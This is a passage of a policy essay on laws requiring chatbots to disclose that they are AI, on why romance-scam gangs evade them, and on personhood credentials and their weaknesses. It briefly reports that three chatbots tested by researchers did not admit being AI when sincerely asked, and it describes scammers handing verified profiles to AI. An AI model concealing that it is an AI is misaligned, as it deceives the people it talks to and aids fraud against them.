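The EU has the broadest rule that directly concerns chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers, the companies or public bodies that supply an AI system under their own name, to design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must be told this at the start of the first interaction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

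The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, did not move that date. The amendments came into force on 27 July and delayed other parts of the Act, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). One change gave systems already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm. That deadline has now passed.

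A provider does not have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission wants authorities to interpret this exception narrowly. That seems wise, given how often people in Turing tests mistook the machine for the human even though they knew that one of their partners was a machine.

Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* points out that the Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while the Commission's guidelines also cover AI agents that are merely capable of it, such as one that answers its owner's letters or negotiates a purchase. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree.

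American states have passed narrower laws.

| Law | In effect from | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chatbots | August 2026 | Providers of AI systems | Design the system so that people know it is AI, unless this is obvious |
| EU AI Act, deepfakes and public-interest text | August 2026 | Organisations and professionals who use AI | Label deepfakes, and AI text on public matters that no human has reviewed |
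| California, bots | July 2019 | Anyone using a bot to sell something or influence a vote | Do not deceive people about its being a bot |
| California, companion chatbots | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Say that it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; remind known minors every three hours |
| New York, companion chatbots | November 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots | Say that it is AI at the start and every three hours |
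| Maine | September 2025 | Businesses using chatbots in trade | Give notice if a customer could take the chatbot for a human |
| Utah | May 2024 | Businesses using generative AI with customers | Admit that it is AI when a customer clearly asks |

California's older law applies only if the person running the bot intends to mislead people about what it is in order to deceive them about a sale or an election, so it doesn't cover a bot that befriends people for other purposes. The newer California law also requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. New York requires a similar procedure, enforced by its attorney general. These rules address the harms alleged in the companion chatbot lawsuits. Users in those cases usually knew the partner was artificial, so the procedures may matter more than reminders that the chatbot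 isn't human.

Since September 2025, China has required platforms, as well as the companies that generate content, to check for AI-generated material and label it. The EU Act places no such duty on platforms that only carry other people's content, though the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) encourage platforms to preserve any existing marks.

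### Why fraudsters won't comply

Disclosure would ruin most frauds, and a fine for failing to disclose would do little to deter someone who already risks up to 20 years in an American prison for wire fraud. Most of the authorities that enforce disclosure rules also can't reach the scam gangs in Myanmar and Cambodia.

The EU rules wouldn't cover much of what the gangs do, even if the gangs obeyed them. The chatbot rule applies only when the AI communicates with the person directly, without a human in between, which excludes a worker pasting ChatGPT's replies into WhatsApp. An AI-written love letter in a private chat also falls outside the Act's rules on deepfakes and text. Its definition of a deepfake covers images, sound and video but not text, and its labelling rule for text applies only to material published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The Act exempts purely personal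 use, but the Commission treats regular earnings as a sign of professional activity, so a full-time romance scammer would count as a professional.

The law can do more through the companies whose products fraudsters use. A provider could train its chatbot to admit that it is an AI whenever someone sincerely asks, whatever its persona. The three models Gressel and colleagues tested did not do this. Such training wouldn't stop a gang that runs an open model on its own computers, but it would make the most convenient products less useful for fraud.

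Disclosure by honest chatbots could make people too trusting of accounts without a label. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people were more inclined to believe the false ones that didn't. Suppose 1,000 accounts write to you, of which 90 are honest chatbots and 10 are fraudulent ones. If the honest chatbots all disclose, 910 accounts are left without a label, and 1.1% of them are fraudulent, up from 1% of the original thousand. A missing label is therefore no evidence against fraud, although many people would find it reassuring.

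### How a personhood credential works

Since the people running fakes won't label them, another possibility is for real people to prove they are real. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. It relies on AI being unable to turn up in the physical world or break modern cryptography.

At enrolment, an issuer, such as a state government, first checks that the applicant is a real person who hasn't received a credential from it before. It might do this in person or by examining a passport, which its owner had to obtain in person. In a common design, the applicant's phone then creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. The issuer knows that this person has a credential but can't recognise the credential later.

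When the holder joins a dating site, the phone combines the secret number with the site's name to produce a pseudonym. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the pseudonym comes from a validly signed credential without revealing which one. The site learns that a person is joining but nothing about who they are.

The phone always produces the same pseudonym for a given site, so the site can recognize and refuse a person who tries to open a second account. If the site bans someone, that person can't come back under a new name with the same credential. The phone produces a different pseudonym for each site, so two sites can't tell that they share a customer, even if they and the issuer pool their records.

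Each person can get only one credential from each issuer, but Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single one controls who counts as a person. If a site accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can open five accounts. A network of 1,000 fake profiles would then need the credentials of at least 200 people, whereas today it needs 1,000 email addresses. This would seriously hinder the swarms of political personas that researchers fear. The credentials would also let a site give an AI agent a verified account on behalf of a real but anonymous owner, who would lose the right to such an account if the agent misbehaved.

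### Exclusion, power and borrowed credentials

Some people would find it hard to get a credential. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identification, and refugees often lose theirs. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics, and readers might then dismiss the critics' posts as the work of bots, a liar's dividend created by the remedy. Adler and colleagues answer that the alternatives may be worse, since websites that can't tell people from bots might demand a passport. They add that a credential could help some of the 3.3 billion people who lack an official digital identity. These are fair answers as long as the credential stays optional for basic services.

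Issuers and large websites would also gain power. An issuer could sell fraudulent credentials or use them itself, and a large website could decide whose credentials to accept. Having more issuers reduces each one's power but weakens the limit on fakes, because with 20 issuers one person could open 20 accounts. Adler and colleagues recommend audits and public oversight. Several of the paper's writers worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind Worldcoin, an existing system for proving personhood. The paper states that it does not endorse Worldcoin, but readers may reasonably notice the connection between a company whose products make fakes cheaper and one that sells a way to tell people from fakes.

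The most serious objection to using credentials against fraud is that people can lend, sell or lose them. A credential proves that a person enrolled, but not that a person is typing. Adler and colleagues concede that someone could open one verified dating profile and hand it to an AI to run a scam. They expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site sets no limit, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs. Short expiry dates and repeated checks would make a borrowed credential less useful but would inconvenience everyone else.

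Credentials would raise the price of a fake account from almost nothing to whatever a real person charges for the use of their credential. Spam that earns a few cents per account would no longer be profitable. But a romance-baiting gang that can take $100,000 from one victim could easily afford to pay a stranger $100 for a credential, and a scam compound could get credentials from its own staff without paying. The division in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues mapped had about 300 staff. If each of them enrolled with five issuers, willingly or not, the gang would have 1,500 verified profiles, all belonging to real people.

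A victim might then trust such a profile more because of the check. Adler and colleagues worry that if abuse continues among verified users, people may feel pressed to reveal more about themselves to show that they can be trusted. They would then lose the anonymity that the cryptography was designed to protect, even though the cryptography itself had not been broken.
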